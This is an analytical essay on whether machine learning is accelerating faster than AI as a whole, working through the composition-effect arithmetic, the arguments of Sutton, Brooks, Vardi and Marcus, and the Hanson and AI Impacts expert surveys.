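# Is Machine Learning Progress Accelerating Faster than AI as a Whole?

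## What the claim compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Machine learning (ML) is the part of AI whose methods fit their behaviour to data, including neural networks and the large language models built from them. The rest of AI consists of symbolic AI, search, planning and constraint solving. Many people have the impression that progress in machine learning is accelerating faster than progress in AI as a whole.

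The claim compares machine learning (ML) with AI as a whole, which includes ML. ML's share of AI has also changed a great deal since about 2012. Simple arithmetic shows that these two facts can make the claim true or false almost regardless of how fast methods are improving.

### The parts of the field

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what software the European Union's AI Act covers. They divide AI techniques into two families, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. One of their examples of machine learning is a spam filter. People label a large number of emails as spam or not spam, and a program finds the patterns that separate the two groups and uses them to sort new mail, without anyone writing the rule down.

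Symbolic AI belongs to the second family. It works on explicit rules, logic or symbols that people write. In an early expert system for medical diagnosis, for example, doctors stated which symptoms point to which diseases, and the program applied their rules to a patient. Search tries out possibilities systematically. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent makes the strongest replies. Planning finds a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, such as the order in which a warehouse robot should move shelves to reach the one at the back. Constraint solving looks for an arrangement that meets every condition on a list, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once.

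These four overlap (most planners search, and most work on explicit rules), but here they count together as the rest of AI.

They also remain in heavy use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of 24 researchers to assess the discipline. According to the panel's report (AAAI, 2025), engineers use constraint solvers and SAT solvers to verify computer hardware and software, check the safety of communications protocols, design proteins and test whether neural networks withstand adversarial attacks. A SAT solver determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The panel adds that formal reasoning of this kind is "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI.

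The earliest AI research, from the Logic Theorist program of 1956 onwards, dealt largely with reasoning, and expert systems were the commercial success of the 1980s. According to the panel, learning from data on a large scale later became possible because the internet captured human activity in digital form and computing power increased greatly. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) describes the role of computing power in more detail. Faster processors let researchers train neural networks with more parameters on bigger data sets within a reasonable time, and the larger networks solved harder tasks. They also let researchers run more experiments, which sped up the search for better algorithms.

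Studies of the research literature agree fairly well that AI research shifted toward deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, between about 2010 and 2015. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (2022) sorts the field's themes over seven successive periods by how developed they were and how closely they connected to other themes. It places expert systems and symbolic AI in the "decline" class in all seven periods, while deep learning appears as a niche theme in 2010 and as a well-developed, central one from 2015. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) dates the growing dependence on deep learning, and on the computation it needs, from 2012. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that research became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012 and then began to concentrate again, a reversal it tentatively links to deep learning.

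Deep learning gained ground within machine learning. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) traces topics through a large archive of preprints and finds that the share of those leaning towards symbolic techniques fell. It finds that the share of machine learning outside deep learning also fell slightly, mostly since the mid-2010s.

The result was visible in the society's own conference by January 2026. AAAI (2026) published the main technical tracks in 43 issues. Computer vision fills 13 of them, machine learning 11 and natural language processing 6. Knowledge representation and reasoning has one issue. Planning, reasoning under uncertainty, and search share another, and constraint satisfaction shares one with data mining. The first three areas fill 30 of the 43 issues, but this only roughly measures ML's share because vision and language are problems, not methods. Most work in both areas does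 now use learned systems.

Some of the shift may reflect a change in what researchers call their work. According to the AAAI panel, many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" before deep learning took off, and preferred to stress the statistical rigour of their work. Any count of "AI" from those years that relied on authors' own descriptions would have missed some machine learning that the same authors would call AI today.

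### Ahead, faster and speeding up

ML's dominance of the conference programme is weak evidence of how fast it is progressing, and weaker evidence of whether that rate is rising. People who say that machine learning is "pulling away" may be making any of four claims. In the table, g is the yearly rate of progress on some agreed measure, and g' is the change in that rate from one year to the next.

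| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| ML is ahead | level of ML > level of the rest |
| ML improves faster | g(ML) > g(rest) |
| ML is speeding up | g'(ML) > 0 |
| ML is speeding up more than AI as a whole | g'(ML) > g'(AI) |

The difference between the second claim and the third causes most of the confusion. Suppose a system scores 100 on an open-ended measure and improves by 40% a year. Its next scores are 140, 196 and about 274. The yearly gain grows from 40 points to 56 to about 78, so a chart of the scores bends steeply upwards, but the rate stays at 40%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes take up equal distances, the scores form a straight line. Progress on that scale is fast but not accelerating, while someone counting points would conclude that it is accelerating. The scale therefore has to be chosen before the two rates of progress are compared.

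There is some reason to treat the straight line as the normal case. Brundage cites work on many technologies which found that a simple exponential trend often fit the record surprisingly well. If ML followed this pattern, its progress would be rapid but g'(ML) would be close to zero.

None of the four claims guarantees the next. A field can be ahead while barely improving. It can improve at 40% a year while another improves at 10%, even if both rates stay constant. It can also speed up while the other field speeds up more. If ML went from 40% to 42% a year while the rest of AI went from 10% to 15%, the third claim would hold, but the fourth would fail if each part's share of AI stayed constant. The fourth can also hold without the third. If ML kept a steady pace while the rest of AI slowed down, ML would be "accelerating more" than the whole only in the sense that the whole was decelerating.

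Even the first claim has to account for computing power. Brundage points out that the best result in machine vision depends on whether the algorithm runs on an average consumer computer or on the world's largest cluster, and he suggests speaking of "states of the art" in the plural. Rates of progress also depend on computing power. If a neural network trained on a huge cluster is compared with a solver run on a desktop, the difference in results reflects the hardware as well as the methods. If one method gets more computing power every year, the gains from that will look like progress in the method itself.

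### The arithmetic of a part and its whole

Let w be ML's share of AI as a whole, a number between 0 and 1. The rate of the whole is then the weighted average of the rates of its two parts:

g(AI) = w·g(ML) + (1 − w)·g(rest)

If AI as a whole is a sum, such as the monetary value of all the work that AI systems do, the formula is exact and w is ML's share of that sum. If there is no natural sum, someone has to choose the weights (shares of papers, spending, or use), and the formula defines an index. Either way, the measurements must be comparable. Hernández-Orallo (2016) warns in *AI Evaluation* that if one problem is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate any average of the two.

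Both the rates and the share can change over time. Taking the change per year of each term gives

g'(AI) = w·g'(ML) + (1 − w)·g'(rest) + w'·[g(ML) − g(rest)]

The first two terms together give the average of the parts' accelerations. The third term, the composition effect, is the change in the whole's rate that comes only from a change in the shares. When the faster part is gaining share, this term is positive, and the whole accelerates even if each part's rate stays constant.

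The claim under discussion is that g'(ML) is greater than g'(AI). Substituting the line above for g'(AI) and collecting terms leaves a condition:

(1 − w)·[g'(ML) − g'(rest)] > w'·[g(ML) − g(rest)]

The left side is the difference in acceleration between ML and the rest of AI, multiplied by (1 − w) because ML makes up a fraction w of AI as a whole. The right side is the composition effect. ML must therefore accelerate more than the rest of AI by a margin large enough to cover the composition effect. As long as ML is progressing faster than the rest, the required margin grows with the speed at which ML gains share.

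AI as a whole can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Suppose ML improves by a steady 40% a year and the rest of AI by a steady 10%, while ML's share of AI rises from 20% to 90%. The whole improves by 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16% a year at the start and by 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37% a year at the end. The overall rate more than doubles only because ML's share grows. Anyone who compared just ML and AI as a whole would conclude that AI was accelerating and ML was not, which is the reverse of the popular claim.

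Constant growth rates are enough to move the share that far. If the whole is the sum of ML and the rest, ML grows by a factor of 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27, relative to the rest each year. For ML to go from a fifth of the total to nine tenths, its ratio to the rest must rise 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1, which takes just under fifteen years at that pace. The whole's growth accelerates as ML's share rises, even though neither part's growth rate changes.

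In the next example, ML also speeds up. The two rates are still 40% and 10%, ML already makes up 80% of AI, and its share grows by 3 percentage points a year, so w = 0.8 and w' = 0.03. The right-hand side is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 points. The left-hand side is 0.2 times the difference between ML's acceleration and that of the rest of AI. ML therefore accelerates more than AI as a whole only if that difference is greater than 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, meaning that each year ML's rate must rise by over 4.5 percentage points more than the rest's.

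This condition is hard to meet. If ML's rate rose by 4 points a year, starting from 40%, while the rest of AI stayed at 10%, most observers would say that ML was clearly the part accelerating. Yet AI as a whole would accelerate by 0.8 × 4 + 0.9 = 4.1 points, slightly more than ML. The required margin also grows as ML meets it. After one year at exactly 4.5 points, the gap between the two rates would be 34.5 points, ML's share would be 83%, and the required margin would be about 6.1 points.

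A share that starts at 80% can't grow by 3 points a year for long. Once ML's share levels off, w' is zero, the composition effect disappears, and any lead in acceleration over the rest of AI makes the claim true. But by then the claim means very little. With ML at a constant 95% of AI, a lead of 5 points over the rest would be a lead of only a quarter of a point over the whole, which is probably too small to detect in any data on the field. So the same record of progress could make the claim false while ML's share was growing and barely true afterwards.

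### If the best system stands for the field

Hernández-Orallo describes three ways to score one system over a set of tasks: by its worst result, its best result, or an average. Anyone summing up many systems as "AI" faces the same choice, and news reports generally use the best system.

On that reading, the level of AI as a whole is the higher of two levels, ML's and that of the rest of AI. As long as the rest leads, the claim compares ML with its rivals. Once ML leads, ML and AI as a whole have the same rate and the same acceleration, so the claim that ML is accelerating more is false by definition. With the rates used above, the rate for the whole would jump from 10% to 40% a year when ML overtook the rest, even though neither part's rate had changed.

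Choosing the best system separately for each task can soften this. A solver might then represent AI in checking circuit designs, and a neural network might represent it in recognising images. Averaging the rates over the tasks gives the earlier formula again, except that w is now the share of tasks on which ML leads. Each task on which a quickly improving network overtakes a slowly improving solver adds to the composition effect.

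### Machine learning against the rest of AI

For most purposes it is better to ask whether ML is accelerating more than the rest of AI, that is, whether g'(ML) is greater than g'(rest). This comparison doesn't need a value for w, and there is no agreed one. Counting issues in a set of proceedings (30 of 43) would give about 70%, but counting money or daily users could give a very different figure. The comparison also measures ML against a group that excludes it, so a lead of 5 points appears as 5 points. Comparing ML with the whole of AI is still right for readers who want to know how fast the entire field's output is changing, whatever the cause, because the composition effect is part of that change. The composition effect is a distraction for readers who want to know whether the methods themselves are improving at an increasing pace.

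Changing the question does not remove all composition effects, because each side also mixes different methods. *A narrowing of AI research?*, for example, reports a slight decline in machine learning outside deep learning. If deep learning improves faster than older statistical methods and takes over their share, the average rate for ML will rise even if both kinds of method improve at a constant pace. The average for the rest of AI could likewise fall if slower-improving methods gained share, or it could hide rapid improvement in a branch of constraint solving if a branch of expert systems stagnated.

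The comparison also depends on what counts as AI, and that changes over time. Hernández-Orallo describes what researchers call the "AI effect", in which people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine solves it without anything like full intelligence. If people stop counting solved problems as part of the rest of AI, the problems that remain there are the ones on which progress has been slow.

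Official definitions can have a similar result. The European Commission lists search and optimisation methods among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but its definition of an AI system excludes a chess program that relies on standard look-ahead search and a hand-written scoring rule. It also excludes some systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is only doing basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) calls this reasoning bizarre and argues that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. The Commission also excludes some machine learning, such as models that speed up established physics simulations. The guidelines are non-binding and serve a legal purpose, but a researcher who used them to measure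 progress would drop some methods partly because they were old, and the older methods are mostly in the rest of AI.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, surveys hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. These systems do not clearly belong to either machine learning or the rest of AI. For everything else, the practical solution is to fix the list of methods and tasks at the start, so that a chess or timetabling program that counts as AI in the first year still counts in the last.

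## Four positions on the claim and their arguments

People who agree on which methods count as machine learning can still disagree about whether it is accelerating more than the rest of AI. Some think it is. Others think that growth is steady, that the rest of AI has advanced just as dramatically without being noticed, or that nobody can make the comparison properly. Most of the people below were arguing about which methods work best or deserve attention, and few of them mentioned acceleration, so their arguments have to be interpreted before they can be applied to the claim.

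### Machine learning is pulling away

Furman (2016) expressed this view in *Is This Time Different?*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Council of Economic Advisers. He said that other areas of AI, such as logical reasoning, had not made as much progress recently, and that deep learning might partly substitute for them.

The best-known reason to expect such a gap comes from Sutton (2019), who argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton points out that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. During a single research project, however, the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to write in what experts know. Over a longer period computers become far more powerful, but programs full of expert knowledge are often too complicated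 to benefit. They level off, and simpler methods that can use the extra computation overtake them.

Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some teams built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical and needed much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, neural networks similarly replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen.

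Sutton's other two examples don't favour ML in the same way. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. In the board game Go, he credits both search and learning from self-play. He names search and learning as the two most important ways of using large amounts of computation. Search and expert systems both belong to the rest of AI, but he counts search among the winners and expert systems among the losers.

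Later accounts have credited machine learning with a chess victory that came from search. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 reprint of a *Nature* article, describes the winning chess programs as ones "simply fed lots of game data".

Sutton's argument is also weaker evidence about acceleration than its reputation suggests. If computation gets cheaper at a steady exponential rate, there is no obvious reason for ML progress to speed up. ML would accelerate more than hand-built systems only because progress in those systems, which he expects to plateau, would slow down. Search would keep pace with ML.

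A defender of the claim can close this gap by pointing to growing budgets. If the price of computation halves every two years, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy about 41% more computation each year. If the laboratory also starts doubling its budget every year, it can buy about 183% more each year, and ML could speed up during the shift from the slower growth rate to the faster one. SAT solvers could not have benefited as much from such budgets. As of 2023, they had gained little from the massively parallel chips used to train neural networks.

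The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, disputing the idea that computation alone explained AI's successes. As Bailey (2019) summarizes his argument in *The Wrong Classroom*, search and learning succeeded because people chose good designs and architectures, so the famous successes were never pure search or pure learning. Sutton's own account of vision gives Brooks some support, because Sutton writes that modern networks still build in convolution. Convolution applies the same small filter across a whole image, which is a human idea about how images work.

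This reply changes the explanation of ML's progress, because human ingenuity depends on how many researchers work on a problem, and ML has attracted a great many. It does not show that ML is progressing slowly.

The economist Brad DeLong accepts that the lesson has kept holding, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply, and what people should do about the others. Sutton told *Nature* that the lesson still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". According to *Scientific American*, most AAAI members who answered a 2025 survey thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. That forecast is about where ML will end up, so it is compatible with ML accelerating now.

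### Growth is steady

The steady-growth position holds that the long-run growth rate is roughly constant and that people who see acceleration are mistaking something else for it. This position has no manifesto as famous as Sutton's. The economist Robin Hanson probably holds a similar view, and his informal survey of AI researchers found little sense of acceleration in their own subfields. Brundage's observation that simple exponential trends fit many technologies also supports the position.

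Single innovations are one source of the mistake. Suppose performance grows by 30% a year, except for one year when a new method doubles it. A score of 100 would rise to 130, then 260, then 338. Someone who looked only at the first two years would see growth jump from 30% to 100%, but it returns to 30% in the third. On a logarithmic chart, this appears as a step between two parallel lines.

Changes in the tests can create the same impression. Hernández-Orallo points out that test designers usually add harder problems as systems master the easy ones. Scores on the new problems start low and have plenty of room to rise, so the newest test tends to show rapid gains.

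Even a constant rate of progress can suddenly change what a system is useful for. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, as a turning point for AI-assisted programming. The post quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who describes models getting "incrementally better" until they cross "an invisible capability line" and many harder problems become solvable.

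This can happen, for example, if a system's error rate per step halves every year on a 100-step task that fails when any step goes wrong.

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |

The system goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable in three years, although its errors fall at the same rate throughout.

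Short-term impressions have also conflicted. In the lecture slides *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, Vardi cites press reports from November 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing less progress despite higher costs. A year later, programmers were describing an upturn. Someone who believes in steady growth can treat both impressions as noise around one trend.

Holders of this position can explain away almost any evidence. If innovations arrive more often, the long-run growth rate rises. In the example above, one doubling every five years gives average growth of about 42% a year, and one every two years gives about 61%. Calling each doubling a one-off would hide this acceleration. To make the position testable, its defenders would have to say in advance how long a steeper slope must last before they accept it as a new trend.

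### The rest of AI has advanced out of sight

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, has opened a lecture with Furman's remark about logical reasoning and used the lecture to explain how wrong he thinks the remark is. In *The Automated-Reasoning Revolution*, he calls two decades of improvement in SAT solvers revolutionary and suggests that the field needs better marketing, such as the name "Deep Solving".

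When Vardi was a graduate student, SAT was known as a problem to avoid. Vardi (2018) recalls that computer scientists generally considered it intractable until a "quiet, but dramatic, revolution" made very large cases routine. The central technique is conflict-driven clause learning. A solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible, adds a condition that rules out that combination, and jumps back to try again. Vardi names GRASP (1996) and Chaff (2001) as the key tools. By 2014, hardware and software designers were using solvers every day, some on problems with millions of variables (Vardi, 2014, *Communications of the ACM*).

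Solvers have also settled mathematical questions. Vardi's example in the National Academies' *Overview and Grand Vision* (2023), the record of a workshop, is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with x² + y² = z² all have the same colour. Each number becomes a variable that is true for red and false for blue. For 3, 4 and 5, at least one variable must be true and at least one must be false, and every other such triple gives the same two conditions. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to prove in 2016 that no colouring meets all these conditions.

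The public never sees most of this work. Vardi's example is a circuit that divides one 128-bit number by another. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, and an engineer can write only about 20 test cases a day. Engineers instead describe the kinds of input likely to cause trouble, and a constraint solver generates test cases that fit. Vardi calls this the de facto industry standard. Armin Biere, who builds SAT solvers, makes the same complaint about recognition more lightly. In *Fueling the SAT Revolution in Automated Reasoning* (2022), he presents automated reasoning as the biggest thing in computer science this century, a joke he admits to stealing from Clark Barrett.

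In his later slides, Vardi calls progress in both fields revolutionary. He describes the change in computer science as a "paradigm glide", in which data-based methods such as machine learning refine model-based methods without replacing them. For instance, a company could show that a self-driving car is safe by driving it a billion miles, or by combining a million miles of data with logical reasoning about the car's behaviour.

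The weakness in Vardi's argument is that its evidence is old. The tools he names date from 1996 and 2001, and the performance chart he still showed in 2023 ends in 2012. If solvers improved sharply around 2000 and steadily since, their progress is no longer accelerating. Vardi also acknowledged in 2014 that researchers did not understand why their heuristics worked so well, or why they worked less well on some problems. He thought the field needed that understanding for the revolution to continue "unabated".

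Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of pure neural networks, makes a different case for the rest of AI. He and Belle reject the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and expect more from hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says the advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He says one of its central components is largely a set of hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points, and he credits this symbolic part for the advance. If he is right, some of the progress people attribute to ML came from the rest of AI.

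*November Inflection* explains the same product differently, emphasising the new Opus 4.5 model coupled with the Claude Code software around it. Willison's comment is also about models improving. Counting if-then rules can't show whether the model or the software deserves more credit, because almost all ordinary software contains such rules. A fairer test would run old and new models inside the same surrounding software, then run one model inside old and new versions of that software. Whichever change produced the larger improvement would deserve more of the credit.

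### The comparison is badly posed

Vardi and Marcus both describe learning and logic as suited to different tasks. Vardi's slides compare machine learning to fast thinking ("Is this a stop sign?") and logic to slow thinking ("Should you stop at a stop sign?"). Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, considers language models efficient at recognising patterns when perfect results aren't necessary, but inefficient at reasoning out a plan. If learning and logic do different jobs, it is hard to say what it would mean for one to speed up more than the other.

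How researchers test their systems reflects this division. Hernández-Orallo lists a competition for theorem provers and another for planners, while machine learning has its own data sets and contests. He does not discuss the claim, but he identifies a difference in measurement that matters for it. When an answer has to be correct or optimal, researchers measure how much time or memory a program needs to find it, and when approximate answers will do, they also measure error. A solver that takes half as long and an image classifier that makes half as many mistakes have both improved by a factor of two, but that doesn't make the two improvements equal.

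The problem also exists within ML. Hernández-Orallo reports that machine learning researchers generally believe they should not average results over several data sets, because the scores are not on a common scale. If they can't combine scores from two image tests, combining scores from an image test and a theorem-proving contest looks hopeless.

He answers that researchers can put scores on a common scale "to some extent". They could, for example, convert each kind of mistake into its cost in euros. A solver's running time also has a price, so researchers could in principle compare the two traditions in monetary terms. The result would depend heavily on which users and which mistakes they chose to price.

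Part of the claim can hold without a common unit. Suppose researchers record each side's progress on its own logarithmic scale. Replacing a measure with its square doubles both its rate of progress and its acceleration, but cannot turn acceleration into deceleration. So if ML were speeding up and solvers were slowing down, ML would be accelerating more in any of these units, but if both were speeding up, the answer could depend on the units chosen.

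Both traditions have also attempted some of the same tasks, most obviously chess. Even there, neither has clearly won, because the leading chess program, Stockfish, now combines a neural network with symbolic search.

### Where the positions part

The four positions make different predictions on four points. The table gives the version of each that is easiest to check.

| Position | Boundary of ML | Unit of progress | Break in ML's trend | People and money |
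|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML is pulling away | ML leads even if hybrids are left out | ML leads on several different units | A lasting rise in ML's rate, with none in the rest | More computation explains much of the rise; more researchers explain little |
| Growth is steady | Moving methods across it causes steps, not new slopes | Acceleration disappears on a logarithmic scale | Jumps, followed by a return to the old rate | Growing budgets keep the rate constant |
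| The rest advanced out of sight | Crediting symbolic parts of hybrids narrows the gap | Solvers gain as much on their own measures | Solvers had a break of their own around 1996–2001 | ML's lead shrinks after allowing for its larger budgets |
| The comparison is badly posed | The answer changes with the boundary | The answer changes with the unit | Different tests break at different dates | Progress per dollar has no common unit either |

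The boundary between machine learning and the rest of AI is disputed even for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's well-known program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Vardi's slides describe it as a machine learning success that incorporates physical and biological knowledge, while Marcus counts it as neurosymbolic. Names can also mislead, since the solver in conflict-driven clause learning derives new conditions by logic instead of fitting them to data.

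The number of variables a solver can handle is a misleading measure of progress unless the problems compared are of a similar kind. Modern solvers handle real industrial problems with millions of variables, but Vardi notes that some problems with only a few hundred cannot be solved by any existing solver.

A break in ML's trend would help most in deciding between the first position and the second. It would not refute Vardi, who already calls ML's progress revolutionary. It would support the claim about acceleration only if the rest of AI had not sped up as much over the same years.

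People and money are the hardest to separate from the methods. Vardi contrasts the roughly $1.5 billion that the US National Science Foundation's computing directorate had in 2024 with a Google executive's statement that the company would spend more than $100 billion on AI. He uses the figures to show that computing research has moved to large technology companies. They don't fairly measure the funding gap between ML and the rest of AI, because the foundation also pays for ML research and Google's figure is not tied to a single year. A fair test would compare spending on each side over the same period, with computing costs separated from researchers' salaries. Sutton's argument implies that progress will follow spending on computing, while Brooks's gives more weight to spending on researchers.

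## What researchers say about progress in their own subfields

Asking researchers how far their own subfield has come, and whether its progress is speeding up, avoids some of the disputes over units. Each expert judges one field against its own goal, so nobody has to compare a solver's running time with an image classifier's error rate. Two surveys took this approach in the 2010s. Robin Hanson informally questioned about fifteen experts from many parts of AI, and the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than a hundred machine learning researchers.

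### Hanson's informal survey

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI that focuses on methods based on probability theory. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at conferences, talks and private events for their own estimates, and added their answers to the post.

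He wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define a field by the parts that went well. Peter Norvig, for example, told him that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. Someone who defined language research by its successes would leave out question answering.

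AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, updated until 2020) lists the answers by subfield. The table below adds what Hanson recorded about when the pace changed.

| Year | Subfield and expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability-based AI (UAI attendees) | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 10% | Steady |
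| 2013 | Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall) | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Natural language processing (Claire Cardie) | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction (Boi Faltings) | Past human level at the start | No answer |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Early human vision (Timothy Meese) | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi) | 10% | Slower |
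| 2015 | No particular subfield (Margaret Boden) | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | Big data analysis (David Kelley) | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Constraint satisfaction (Henry Kautz) | At human level at the start, now beyond | No answer |
| 2016 | Language (Henry Kautz) | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Robotics (Jeff Legault) | 5% | Faster, in the last 5 years only |
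| 2017 | Human-understandable explanation (Thore Husfeldt) | Under 0.5% | No answer |

If Norvig and the UAI group each count as one respondent, three thought progress was steady, four thought it was getting faster and two thought it was slowing down. The other six didn't comment on pace, possibly because Hanson didn't ask them about it.

These answers initially seem to support the claim that machine learning is accelerating more than AI as a whole. Analogical reasoning, knowledge representation and constraint reasoning fall outside machine learning, and none of the three experts in these fields saw acceleration. Language and big data analysis, where Kautz and Kelley saw acceleration, relied heavily on learning from data by the mid-2010s.

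The dates of the answers explain the pattern about as well as the subfields do. Everyone who answered in 2012 thought progress was steady, including the UAI researchers, whose probabilistic methods are close to machine learning. All four "faster" answers came between 2014 and 2016, and three of those experts said the acceleration had happened in the previous few years. Mitchell and Shanahan might have answered differently in 2016. After 2012, Rossi was the only expert outside machine learning who gave Hanson a view on pace, so the apparent difference between machine learning and the rest of AI depends largely on her answer.

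Her answer is also hard to reconcile with her colleagues' answers. She put constraint reasoning 10% of the way to human level, while Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction had reached or passed that level twenty years earlier. They may have had different tasks in mind, such as solving a timetabling problem that someone has already written down formally, or working out what the constraints are.

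Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the starting date. Hanson saw no acceleration in probability-based AI over twenty years, but thought it fair to say that progress had slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

Hanson used the answers mainly to estimate when AI would reach human level. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380. The remainder is 180 years at 10%, 80 years at 20%, and more than 1,980 years at under 1%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI) for Hanson's respondents. This matches an answer of 5% given in 2012, because eight of the 380 years had passed by 2020.

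These sums compare rates of progress, not changes in those rates, so they don't bear directly on the claim.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators put a more careful version of Hanson's question to machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. Respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress:

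- A: where the area was when they started working in it
- B: where it was now
- C: where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies

Researchers estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C their area had covered. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area, or about the same in both.

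In all, 67% chose the second half. In its 2020 reanalysis, AI Impacts also individually extrapolated 107 of the 111 responses in a straight line to human level. The other four respondents said their area had already reached or passed human level.

| Group of respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Named ML as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Named a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 |
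| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

The reported group sizes contain an error. The 69 people who named machine learning as a whole and the 70 who named a narrow subfield add up to 139, but there were only 107 responses. The split by length of career does add up to 107, with groups of 69 and 38. Someone may have copied the 69 from that split into the other, in which case 37 people named machine learning as a whole, but that is a guess.

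Even if the numbers were correct, the gap between 32 and 44 years would be weak evidence for or against the claim. The narrow subfields are mostly parts of machine learning, or areas such as speech recognition and computer vision that depend on it. Of the areas AI Impacts lists, only "planning algorithms" clearly belongs to the rest of AI. Most people in both groups also said their area was accelerating, so there is no obvious difference between the groups on acceleration.

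The 12-year gap is odd. Machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once its subfields have, so the broad estimate ought to be the later one. When respondents thought of the field as a whole, they may have pictured something easier than human-level performance in every subfield.

Using human level as the goal also understates progress in some of the rest of AI. AI Impacts reasonably dropped the four areas that had already reached human level, because it wanted to know how long the others would take. In a broader sample, though, the same rule would exclude constraint satisfaction as Faltings and Kautz described it. The average would then omit one of the most successful parts of the rest of AI, along with any progress it made beyond human level.

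### Why the two surveys differ

Hanson's respondents, who came from across AI, had a median of 372 years to go, compared with 36 for the machine learning researchers. This gap does not by itself show that machine learning was progressing ten times as fast as the rest of AI.

Much of the gap comes from differences in career length. Hanson asked only people with about twenty years in their field, while most of the 2016 respondents had under ten. Among the eight 2016 respondents with at least twenty years, the median was 142 years, which shrinks the gap from a factor of ten to 2.6. Eight people are too few to say whether the remaining difference comes from the subfields, from Hanson's rule about old definitions, or from chance.

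Career length can have this effect even if everyone judges progress perfectly. Suppose a field covers half a percentage point of the distance to human level each year for 15 years, then 2 points a year for 5 years. A researcher who was there for all 20 years has seen it cover 17.5% of the distance, so she calculates 20 / 0.175 = 114 years for the whole distance, with 94 still to go. A colleague who started 5 years ago has seen the field cover 10 of the 92.5 points that remained when he started, or 10.8%. The same method gives him 46 years in total, with 41 to go.

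| | Veteran (20 years) | Newcomer (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of distance covered | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Estimated years still to go | 94 | 41 |
| Faster half of career | Second | About the same |

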